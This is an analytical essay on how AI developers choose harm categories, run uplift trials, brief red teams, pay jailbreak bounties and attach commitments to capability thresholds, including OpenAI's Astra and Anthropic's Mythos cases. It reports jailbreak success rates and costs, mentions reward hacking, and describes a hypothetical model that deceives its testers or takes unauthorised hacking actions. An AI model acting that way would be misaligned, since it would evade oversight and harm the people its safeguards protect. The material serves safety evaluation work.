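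OpenAI's two main reasons were that persuasion risks didn't fit the criteria, in particular the definition of severe harm, and that many of them need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It gave as examples its work on C2PA, a technical standard for recording where a picture or video came from, and its support for state bills on the same subject in Florida and California. OpenAI said it would deal with the remaining risks through rules for its models and users and by investigating misuse.

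Persuasion didn't become a research category either, which implies that OpenAI saw little potential for severe harm in it or thought its other measures were enough. The research category for long-range autonomy does include successful "social engineering", which means tricking people into things like giving away a password. The research categories therefore cover a model that talks a network administrator into granting it access, but not one that talks a million voters into staying at home.

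An anonymous researcher outside OpenAI defended the decision in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). He said persuasion is hard to evaluate before release, and more amorphous and ambivalent than help with a chemical weapon or a cyberattack. Persuasion can also make people better informed. Goldman and Kahn mention research at Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. A threshold that stopped the release of every persuasive model would also stop models that are good at explaining vaccines.

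Courtney Radsch, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told Goldman and Kahn that the decision "ignores context", since persuasion could be far more dangerous to children, people who know little about AI and people in authoritarian states. A limit set in thousands of deaths isn't designed to account for these differences. Oren Etzioni, founder of TrueMedia, which offers tools against manipulated media, thought it was a mistake to downgrade the risk of persuasion while models were becoming more persuasive. Looking at the framework as a whole, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies would lower the priority of particular risks just as their models began to approach them.

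The most detailed reply came from thezvi, who thinks that "instantaneous or irremediable" is the only criterion that could technically exclude persuasion. Thezvi accepts the purpose of the criterion, because a company can leave out a harm that people can deal with once it starts. But people who have been persuaded may not want to undo the result. OpenAI's 2023 framework described a "critical" level of persuasion at which a model could get almost anyone to act "on a belief that goes against their natural interest". Such a model could presumably also persuade its testers that it wasn't persuasive. Thezvi also doubts that society could adapt to it, even with advance warning.

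This objection is strong when applied to the 2023 critical level but weaker when applied to today's models. A voter who has changed her mind about a tax can change it back after hearing a better argument. The disagreement is largely about whether the criteria should cover today's models or the worst model that might arrive. OpenAI judges hacking by its worst scenarios, including finding unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, so it is hard to see why it should judge persuasion by milder ones.

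The EU and Google DeepMind could decide differently because their criteria differ. Under the Code, a harm can be systemic without being sudden, and damage to democratic processes counts even if it hasn't been expressed in deaths or dollars. Goldman and Kahn report that while the Code was in draft, some members of the European Parliament complained that it had made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary. Google DeepMind's framework covers manipulation that could reasonably lead to "large scale harm", also without giving a figure.

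The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework added lower thresholds for "significant" harm alongside those for "severe" harm, but only for CBRN weapons and for AI research and misalignment. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, written by a member of the research group GovAI, welcomed the earlier warning but criticized the framework for not explaining how a significant CBRN risk differs from a severe one. If nobody can tell the two levels apart for chemical weapons, they will be harder still to distinguish for manipulation, where even the higher level is exploratory.

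Google DeepMind (2026) has begun to measure manipulation with an experiment that tests both whether it works (efficacy) and how readily the model attempts it (propensity). The researchers record participants' attitudes and randomly assign each participant to one of three groups. One group gets material that doesn't come from an AI, and the other two encounter a model that has been steered either explicitly or less directly. The researchers then measure attitudes again, observe what participants do, and debrief them. The experiment doesn't show that laboratory results predict election outcomes, but it is a fairly ordinary controlled trial, so persuasion can be tested before release.

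Because of the law, OpenAI has partly restored a category that its own criteria had removed. The framework it wrote for regulators in May 2026 defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", including election interference and other coordinated campaigns. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three categories, but says its approach to manipulation is still at an early stage.

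### What the experiments favour

Two experiments published in 2026 give better evidence than either side had in 2025. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), by Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. The AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donation result matters because people who say they have changed their minds don't always act on it.

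This result supports the EU's and Google DeepMind's decisions. It shows that researchers can measure persuasion against a demanding human standard, which weakens the argument that the subject is too vague to test. It also helps the case that persuasion meets the "net new" criterion. A political party can hire a few champion debaters, but it can't put one in conversation with every voter. A model that is better than the champions can hold a million conversations at once, which no campaign could have bought in 2021. The experiment doesn't show severe harm, though, because getting people to give more to charity is very different from getting them to act against their own interests.

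Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla ran an experiment with 3,160 people for *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

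The covert result supports OpenAI's decision. One of the worst fears about persuasion is that the owner of a popular chatbot could secretly change its users' opinions, and monitoring by that same company would not protect them. If eight weeks of effort achieves so little, the danger is smaller than it looked. The open result counts against the decision, since a shift of 21 points is very large for one conversation. But open persuasion is visible, so opponents can answer it and investigators can look for it, which fits OpenAI's preference for monitoring after release.

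How much either result matters depends on how many voters are reached. Suppose 40% of voters use the same chatbot and it covertly pushes all of them for eight weeks. If the effect is the same as in the experiment, average opinion among all voters moves by 0.4 points. An open persuader would get the same average shift by having one conversation each with about 2% of voters, because 2% of 21 is roughly 0.4. In an electorate of 50 million, that is about a million conversations, which is a lot for human canvassers but not for software. The hard part would be getting people to take part. Either campaign could change the result of a very close election, but not of a landslide.

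An average can also hide the people Radsch was worried about. An average shift of one point could mean that everyone moved one point, or that 2% of people moved 50 points and the rest didn't move. A company that wanted to know whether its model was dangerous to lonely teenagers would have to study them separately.

The experiments support measuring persuasion at every major release, and OpenAI's decision not to make it even a research category now looks hard to defend. They give much less support to a threshold that would block a release. Neither study found anything close to the 2023 critical level, and neither provides a basis for choosing the score at which a company should hold a model back. To set that score, OpenAI would first have to decide how serious a manipulated election is, and its definition of severe harm covers only deaths, grave injuries and financial losses.

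## Writing the tests and briefing the red team

Once a team decides to test for a harm, it has to choose what to count, and its taxonomy strongly influences that choice. For example, an AI-assisted attack on a hospital leads to three different tests, depending on whether the team divides harms by capability, actor or victim. The figures in these tests are invented.

### Three tests of one attack

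A team that divides harms by capability tests the model without a human attacker. It builds a practice copy of a hospital's network, gives the model control of one office computer, and records how often the model reaches the server that holds the patient records. Suppose it succeeds in 2 of 40 attempts. The team then knows that the model can do this part of the attack, which matters whoever the attacker is. The chance that a real attack would work also depends on how many tries the attacker gets, so it may be far from 5%. An attacker whose first failure set off an alarm might get only one try, while one who could try 50 times, with a 5% chance each time, would get in at least once about 92% of the time.

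The score also depends on how much time, software and computing power the model gets. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's chemical and biological testing, raised this problem with one of the biology tests. People could spend two to three hours on the task, while the model had two hours of tool use and about $50 worth of text. The reviewers estimated that people had two to ten times the model's resources, so the test may have made the model look weaker than it is. Because a criminal who expects a $500,000 ransom will spend more than $50, a hospital test could easily have the same flaw.

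A team that divides harms by actor recruits people like the members of the extortion gang, who have a stolen password but don't know what to do next. Suppose it finds 120 volunteers with no hacking experience, gives all of them the password and a web browser, and gives 60 of them, chosen at random, the model as well. After two days, nine people with the model have reached the records, compared with one person without it. The success rate is 13 percentage points higher with the model, and because the groups were random, the model is probably the reason.

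This result wouldn't apply to a state's hackers, who could already do all of it. It might not apply to real criminals either, since they can keep trying for months and the volunteers had only two days. The result is also fragile because so few people succeeded. If two more people without the model had got in, the difference would have been 10 points.

A team that divides harms by victim measures what happens to the hospital and its patients. It can't lock a working hospital's records, but it can run an exercise in which staff lose access to a copy of their systems and have to keep treating pretend patients. Suppose one hospital restores its records in nine hours, while another takes 12 days after the same attack because nobody had checked the backups. Recovery time is closer than either success rate to what people care about, and it helps a health service decide where to spend money on defence.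 But it gives almost no information about the model, because the same damage would take just as long to repair if the attackers hadn't used AI.

A team can combine these numbers to estimate how much harm the model adds each year. If gangs attempt 300 such attacks a year and the model raises their success rate by 13 percentage points, it adds 39 successful attacks. At $4 million each, those attacks cause $156 million in damage. The 13 points come from the volunteer trial, and the recovery exercise helps estimate the $4 million. None of the three tests measures the number of attempts, which has to come from police records, insurers or the company's own misuse investigators.

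The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says that setting and evaluating thresholds for advanced cyber threats can be challenging. Tests of the model alone are the easiest to repeat for every release, since a volunteer trial takes weeks to organise and a recovery exercise needs a willing hospital. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which reports how the company tested the models, names four cyber evaluations in its summary (ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym), and all four compare models' own technical skill.

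### Calculating uplift

The 13 points in the volunteer trial are the model's uplift:

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

Suppose that a different model raises novices' chance of carrying out some attack from 2% to 10%, and specialists' chance from 60% to 70%. If 10,000 novices and 100 specialists try the attack, the model has these effects:

| | Novices | Specialists |
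|---|---|---|
| Success rate without the model | 2% | 60% |
| Success rate with the model | 10% | 70% |
| Uplift | 8 points | 10 points |
| People who try | 10,000 | 100 |
| Added successes | 800 | 10 |
| Damage per success (a novice's = 1) | 1 | 100 |
| Added damage | 800 | 1,000 |

Specialists have the larger uplift, but there are so many more novices that they account for 800 of the 810 added successes. Specialists would still account for more of the added damage if each of their successes did more than 80 times as much damage as a novice's. A trial can measure only the success rates. The number of people and the damage come from the threat model, so two teams with identical trial results could reasonably disagree about which group to worry about.

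*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that novice uplift is probably the wrong measure for the very worst risks, because uplift for experts matters more and comes first. A group between novices and experts may also be important. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Experts in the relevant field are more likely to gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting, which a trial that counts only successes could miss.

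*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends dividing the two success rates instead of subtracting them, and using the ratio as the main measure, because it allows comparisons between tasks with different scoring systems. In the example, the ratio is 5 for novices and about 1.2 for specialists, so by this measure novices seem to gain far more. When nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has given people an entirely new ability.

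In a small trial, that warning can be a false alarm. If novices' true success rate without help is 2%, a group of 20 will have no successes about two-thirds of the time. The ratio also doesn't show how likely the attack is, since a rise from 0.001% to 0.005% gives the same ratio of 5 as a rise from 2% to 10%. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids using "uplift" as a label for studies, partly because the word doesn't specify what the researchers estimated. A team can prevent most of this confusion by publishing both success rates.

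### Trials of novices in biology

The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) found that, of seven leading AI companies, only Anthropic had reported a trial of this kind. In Anthropic's trial, contractors in groups of eight to ten spent up to two days drafting a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Researchers have since published much larger trials.

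*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the 153-participant laboratory trial that CSIS cites. The participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the best models of the day from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety filters. The rest had only the internet. Both groups worked for eight weeks without human guidance on tasks such as growing cells and producing a harmless virus, which stood in for the steps of making a dangerous one.

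Four of the 77 people with the models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 people without them (6.6%). This slightly negative uplift was far too small to be statistically significant. People with the models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and got further through the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues used a statistical model to combine the results and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI reduced success, to 2.62.

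*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found much more uplift on tasks done at a computer. The researchers gave 57 novices eight sets of difficult tasks, including programming problems and questions about viruses, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, access to AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Novices with AI also beat experts using only the internet on three of the four sets with expert scores.

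Zhang and colleagues describe the novices as "4.16× more accurate", and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* repeats the figure in almost the same words. The figure is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds of success (the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing). The ratio of their success rates, 17% and 5%, is only about 3.4. Odds ratios are always further from 1 than ratios of success rates, and the gap grows as success becomes more common.

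*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest trial, which covered all four kinds of CBRN weapon. The researchers recruited 527 non-experts to write attack plans. Some used an unreleased model from the start, some used only a search engine, and some wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model's help the next day. Specialists then graded the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

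The study, by researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, found what they call material uplift only for radiological weapons. After the developer added training data aimed at the problem and updated its content filters, the model no longer exceeded the study's limits in a retest. For biology, the study found no material uplift, although specialists rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 19% of cases. Clear instructions from the model don't necessarily make a person's plan better than one based on a web search.

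Uplift counted as "material" only if both the people who started with the model and the people who revised their plans improved by at least 10% of the scale on the same measure. Both improvements also had to be statistically significant after a correction that makes significance harder to reach when researchers test many measures at once. For chemical weapons, the model improved the non-scientific parts of revised plans, but this didn't count as material uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that safety trials should use lenient corrections, because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. Their advice seems better for deciding whether to investigate further, and a stricter rule better for publicly claiming that a model is dangerous.

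The graders assessed the chemical, biological and radiological plans against a scenario with a lone attacker and $7,500. The nuclear scenario had a smuggler with $75,000. The biology result therefore covers one kind of actor with a small budget, not the whole capability category. The model might help a richer attacker more or less than it helps this one.

### Why laboratory and computer results differ

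The obvious explanation is that laboratory work needs practical skill. A model can describe how healthy cells look, but a beginner still has to recognise them. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests watching someone do the work helped more than reading instructions.

Yet many participants failed before practical skill could matter. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND reanalysed one task in the trial. Participants had to choose the right materials and method before starting the practical work. The original coding suggested that 56 people with AI had requested the right materials, and only 12 of them finished the task. But laboratory notebooks showed that many had requested a mix of right and wrong materials and then used the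 wrong ones.

Only 29 people had used a combination that could have worked, so the success rate for the practical part might have been as high as 12 in 29 (41%), rather than 12 in 56 (21%). The models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the most important mistakes. The 2025 trial is therefore a poor guide to what novices could do with a current model.

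Novices also have trouble getting good answers out of models and recognising bad ones. Before the trial, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). But experts wrote those questions in the right technical terms, and a beginner may not know what to ask. In the computer study, the models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing people alone, the model alone and people with the model, so researchers can tell a weak model from a strong one that people use badly.

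Some of the difference comes from how the researchers measured success. Each computer task counted separately, while the main laboratory result required three successes. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025 but weak evidence against a moderate one.

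Results also depend on the information people start with. On one of the eight computer task sets, novices with AI did no better than those without it, perhaps because the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper. A company can also change the baseline deliberately. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that compared how well Beam and another company's model, Kimi K3, helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Novices using Beam scored lower, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. This design measures only what Beam's release would add to the help already available from Kimi K3, so both models could still be far more useful to an attacker than a search engine.

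Laboratory trials can also correct the assumptions behind cheaper tests. The Frontier Model Forum suggests using uplift studies to check whether experts have picked the right bottleneck. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard, because people usually learn it from a mentor, but 55% of participants managed it without AI. A bottleneck assessment built around that step would have measured the wrong obstacle.

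Newer computer tests may be somewhat closer to laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduced a benchmark of 100 tasks in which models interpret raw experimental data. Everyday laboratory data includes failed experiments and blurry images, while older benchmarks often use images that scientists selected for publication. The new benchmark still can't measure whether a novice could do the experiment.

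Even a perfect laboratory trial would measure success at tasks, not damage. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to suppose that a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. An attacker also needs a motive, materials and a way to avoid arrest, and a model that helps with laboratory work may not help much with those.

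### Whom to hire and what to ask them

Red-teamers mostly look for the harms described in their brief. For the hospital attack, a team that divides harms by capability would hire penetration testers, who break into computer systems with the owners' permission, and ask them to make the model take over the practice network. A team that divides harms by actor might hire a former fraud investigator and ask what a gang with a stolen password would want from the model. A team that divides harms by victim would want a nurse or a night manager, who might point out, as a penetration tester probably would not, that losing the telephones would hurt patients sooner than losing the records.

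Gupta and colleagues chose graders who closely matched their categories. They recruited 46 technical specialists, divided almost equally among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 32 specialists in terrorism, organised crime or related police, military or intelligence work. The entry requirements for both groups concern weapons and attackers, and do not include experience of treating casualties or running an emergency service. The graders were therefore better placed to judge whether an attack would work than how well a city would cope.

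A brief should also specify when the exercise ends. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that red-teaming usually stops as soon as the model produces something harmful, before anyone has checked whether a person could use it. Red-team reports rarely include a comparison with a search engine. Suppose a red-teamer persuades a model to explain how criminals move through an office network. If the explanation is in standard security textbooks, she has found a weakness in the safeguards but hasn't shown that the model is dangerous. The brief could ask her to spend another hour looking for the same material elsewhere and to record what she couldn't find.

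### Bounties and filters

A bug bounty pays outsiders to report flaws. Gleave says in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier model developers with any concrete way to report a jailbreak, a method of getting round a model's safeguards. Both run bounties for jailbreaks that produce help with CBRN weapons. That is a sensible use of money, since one reliable jailbreak could undo the protection against the worst misuse. But a bounty limited to CBRN pays nothing for a jailbreak that gets a model to coach a stalker or help extort money from a hospital. People who look for jailbreaks for a living will focus on the ones that earn rewards, and the company will learn less about other kinds of misuse.

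The categories of harm also influence what filters block. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) focuses on safeguards for the three areas that the Forum's members agree on, which do not include fraud. A filter for biological weapons, such as the one Anthropic failed to apply to its contractors, would not stop a request for 5,000 fraudulent emails. Narrow filters have the advantage of interrupting fewer legitimate users, since a filter broad enough to catch every fraud would also block many sales letters.

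Automated red-teaming lets a company or an outside group repeat attacks on these filters whenever a new model appears. The security company Gray Swan tests safeguards against jailbreaks for chemical and biological weapons, using attacks it collects from public competitions. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance of breaking Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon in one attempt at 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological ones.

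FAR.AI, the nonprofit that Gleave leads, instead measures what an attack costs. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes its attempts to make four models help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The attempts succeeded against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 per model, but failed against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A price is more useful than a percentage to a team that starts with the attacker, because the team can compare the price with a gang's budget.

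Jin and colleagues compared their AI judge with three human experts. The judge and the experts broadly agreed on which answers were more harmful, but the judge scored them about 18 points higher on a 100-point scale. For this reason, they use the judge's scores to rank models and not to measure absolute risk. They also found that the models that best resisted attacks gave answers that were no less usable when they did comply, so a low jailbreak rate doesn't mean that the successful jailbreaks are mild.

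### Grading a failed safeguard

Gleave writes that AI companies listen to reports of jailbreaks but dispute how severe the jailbreaks are, set their own timetables for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act. Software companies have long had a common severity scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which helps them decide what to repair first.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a similar scale for AI. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported that the scale rates jailbreaks by how much capability they give an attacker, their scope, and how easy they are to deploy. A common scale should make disputes about severity easier to resolve, because a researcher and a company can argue about a particular score instead of whether a problem is "serious". It could also help bounty programmes set consistent rewards.

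The three headings leave out who gets hurt. Suppose someone finds a prompt that makes any image model undress the person in a photograph. It would be extremely easy to deploy, but the gain in capability would be small, since specialised apps already do this. If the final grade depends heavily on capability gain, this jailbreak could humiliate thousands of people in its first week and still rank below a difficult method that gives a chemist slightly better advice. A company could correct for this by recording the likely victims next to the grade and setting a separate deadline for fixing failures that harm identifiable people.

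### Where the testing effort goes

Companies don't usually publish how many hours or how much money they spend on each category, but their documents provide some clues. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, Anthropic applies its scaling policy to chemical and biological weapons and then to autonomy. The contents list shows about eight pages of biological results, which include expert red-teaming, two uplift trials and several automated tests, and about one page on chemical risks. Page counts are a crude measure, and the difference may partly reflect how much the company is willing to publish about chemical weapons.

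Anthropic's earlier policy had a similar emphasis. Stelling and colleagues found that it set thresholds for CBRN weapons and automated AI research, monitored hacking to a lesser extent, and left out persuasion and loss of control. The company had consulted outside experts, forecasters and public research before choosing, so consulting many sources doesn't guarantee that a policy will cover a broad range of harms.

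Independent testers also concentrate on weapons. Gray Swan's tracker has nine risk areas, but as of its November results it included tests of chemical and biological safeguards for 54 models and tests of "reward hacking", in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, for only 20. Testing an agent in 25 realistic scenarios probably takes more work than sending prompts to a chatbot, which may explain some of the difference.

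Public benchmarks recently had the opposite bias. According to *FORTRESS* (2025), which introduced a set of national-security tests, existing safeguard benchmarks either covered harm very broadly or concentrated on subjects such as social bias, child harm and hate speech, and often under-represented threats to national security. A developer that relied only on public tests in 2025 might therefore have tested for hate speech more carefully than for help with nerve agents.

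A different taxonomy can produce a different set of tests. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses a scheme from the Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI to assess the setting in which people use a model, the source of the threat and the capability that enables it. Its tests cover seven areas: hacking, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. Newer models had gradually worse safety scores for hacking, persuasion and collusion. An American company that copied the three areas in the Frontier Model Forum's report on safeguards would have had no category for persuasion and might have missed the decline in those scores.

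## Setting thresholds and attaching commitments

A developer hasn't committed to act on a bad test result until it states what it will do. In frontier safety frameworks, developers make these commitments one harm category at a time, pairing each capability threshold with a duty that begins when a model crosses it. A company can therefore test carefully for a harm outside its categories without having promised to do anything about the result. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both built models with exceptional hacking ability. OpenAI's framework had a category for hacking but Anthropic's policy didn't, so comparing the two cases gives some evidence of what a category changes.

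### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

For each tracked category, OpenAI writes a threat model of how severe harm could come about, then sets the threshold at the abilities a model would need to make that harm meaningfully more likely. Each category has two levels. A model at the High level makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, while a model at the Critical level opens a new route "with no ready precedent".

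| Category | Ability at High | Duties at High | Ability at Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Helps novices make known threats | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before outside release | Lets experts create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before outside release; safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a general goal |
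| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer, compared with 2024 | Security controls | Fully automates AI research, for example by sustaining five times the 2024 pace for several months |

In all three categories, OpenAI's main duty at the Critical level is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This applies even if the company never plans to release the model.

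The category a danger falls under affects both whether OpenAI has to act and what it has to do. The duties at High differ between categories because the threat models differ. A High rating in any category requires a report on safeguards against misalignment, but only a High rating in hacking requires those safeguards to meet a set standard before large-scale internal use. A model that reached High only in AI research would need better protection against theft, but no new filters before release.

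No benchmark can directly measure whether a model could break into "many" critical systems, so OpenAI uses automated tests. For each test, it chooses in advance an indicative threshold, a score that suggests the model may have crossed the actual capability threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which can decide whether the model has crossed the capability threshold or ask for a slower investigation, such as expert red-teaming.

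Suppose the indicative threshold is 60% on a set of 50 practice break-ins, and a model succeeds at 33 of them (66%). The team then finds that eight of those solutions were in the model's training data. Without those eight tasks, the score is 25 out of 42, or just under 60%. The group could reasonably conclude either that the model met the threshold or that it didn't, and OpenAI's leadership can then accept or reject the group's recommendation, so a written threshold limits the company's discretion but still leaves some.

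### Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a forthcoming model. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards. The framework does require extra precautions for a model even if OpenAI only expects it to reach Critical.

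On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra Critical, the first model it had put at that level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, part of Google's Chrome browser. Astra far outperformed the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

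In tests led by experts, Astra built an attack that ran commands on a computer when its browser opened a single file. It also combined several flaws in a well-defended operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. The designation seems reasonable because hospitals, banks and ministries often use the same software, though it is debatable whether one browser and one operating system amount to "many" critical systems.

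OpenAI tied Astra's release to stronger safeguards. In the company's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to get forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because about one attempt in 12 still got past the model's own refusals, OpenAI also uses separate filters and monitoring. It limited advanced hacking work to a small group of testers at first and planned to widen access for defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

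Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that these precautions might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. OpenAI also estimated that its new internal monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored.

However, OpenAI did not halt all work on Astra. It delayed parts of the model's development and continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. On 28 August, four days before it announced the Critical designation, it restarted a large training run that it had paused. It declared the safeguards good enough for release at the same time as it declared Astra Critical, so the announcement left no period in which the duty to halt clearly applied.

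A strict reader could argue that the duty to halt should have begun on 7 August, when OpenAI first recognised a possible crossing. OpenAI could answer that it must take precautions when a crossing is possible and halt only once it is confirmed. The framework's text supports that answer, but it also makes the strongest duty easy to avoid, because the company decides when a crossing is confirmed.

Outsiders also had little to measure the safeguards against. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but Astra reached that level before the update. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, had already pointed out that OpenAI hadn't worked out how to respond to Critical abilities. The September announcement gives only the outline of a standard, requiring safeguards to deal with both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model.

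### Anthropic's four categories

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, has four categories, none of them for hacking. For these categories, it sets out the measures Anthropic plans to take itself and more ambitious ones that it recommends for the whole industry but doesn't promise to follow alone.

| Category | Threshold, in brief | Anthropic's own plans |
|---|---|---|
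| Known chemical and biological weapons | Significant help for people with basic technical training | Keep or improve current filters, access controls and security |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Can replace scarce, world-leading specialists | Apply similar protections to more uses; advise policymakers on detection |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Has enough access and skill to make sabotage leading towards a global catastrophe plausible | Report on models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring |
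| Automated research | Can replace all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Pursue security projects, log and analyse AI development, test alignment, and publish reports with outside review |

These categories date from version 3.0, which Anthropic published on 24 February 2026. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund compare it with the previous version. Version 3.0 removed nuclear and radiological weapons and all references to cyber operations. Cyber operations had never been a formal category with a threshold, but the old policy had signalled concern by listing them as a capability under "active assessment". The policy doesn't explain the removals, but Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have come to think these risks unlikely to cause catastrophic harm.

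Anthropic has revised the policy four times since then, changing the thresholds for automated research and new weapons but not adding one for hacking. The policy page, updated on 2 December, still lists version 3.4, from July, as current (Anthropic, 2026).

### Restrictions without a threshold

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of the model's hacking ability. Instead, it gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing to find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic had set no threshold for this danger, and it stated in the model's system card that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

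According to the security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic delayed general release until the safeguards for Claude Fable 5 were ready. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5 but a wider set of filters, while Mythos 5 stayed invitation-only.

By October, Anthropic's arrangement looked much like OpenAI's. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that Anthropic's generally available models block most cybersecurity work, because the skills that help a defender repair a flaw can also help a criminal exploit it. Security professionals who pass Anthropic's checks can apply for one of three levels of access with fewer restrictions.

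Anthropic announced another delay on 30 November. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had found that the company's misuse filters did not meet the standard more capable models need. Anthropic also limited employees' use of a new model while it strengthened monitoring. Amodei's concerns included criminals misusing the model and the model taking unauthorised actions such as hacking. He did not rule out extending the delay if progress was unsatisfactory by January. Johnson's account doesn't mention any threshold in the scaling policy.

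The August Risk Report, by contrast, follows the policy's list, so it has no chapter on hacking, though hacking appears elsewhere. For example, the security commentary explains how Anthropic decides whether someone has successfully used Claude's answers to train a rival model. One sign is a real improvement in abilities the company considers high-risk, including hacking. Thezvi finds it odd to exclude hacking from the main threats and thinks that in practice the report needs to deal with it.

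### Did the category matter?

OpenAI had a hacking category when it restricted Astra, but Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview about four months earlier without one, so a company can evidently make this decision without such a category. The cases also differ in that OpenAI was responding to the break-in at Hugging Face as well as to Astra's test results. OpenAI describes its two-week training pause as part of the effort to secure its research systems, so some of the delay would probably have happened under any framework.

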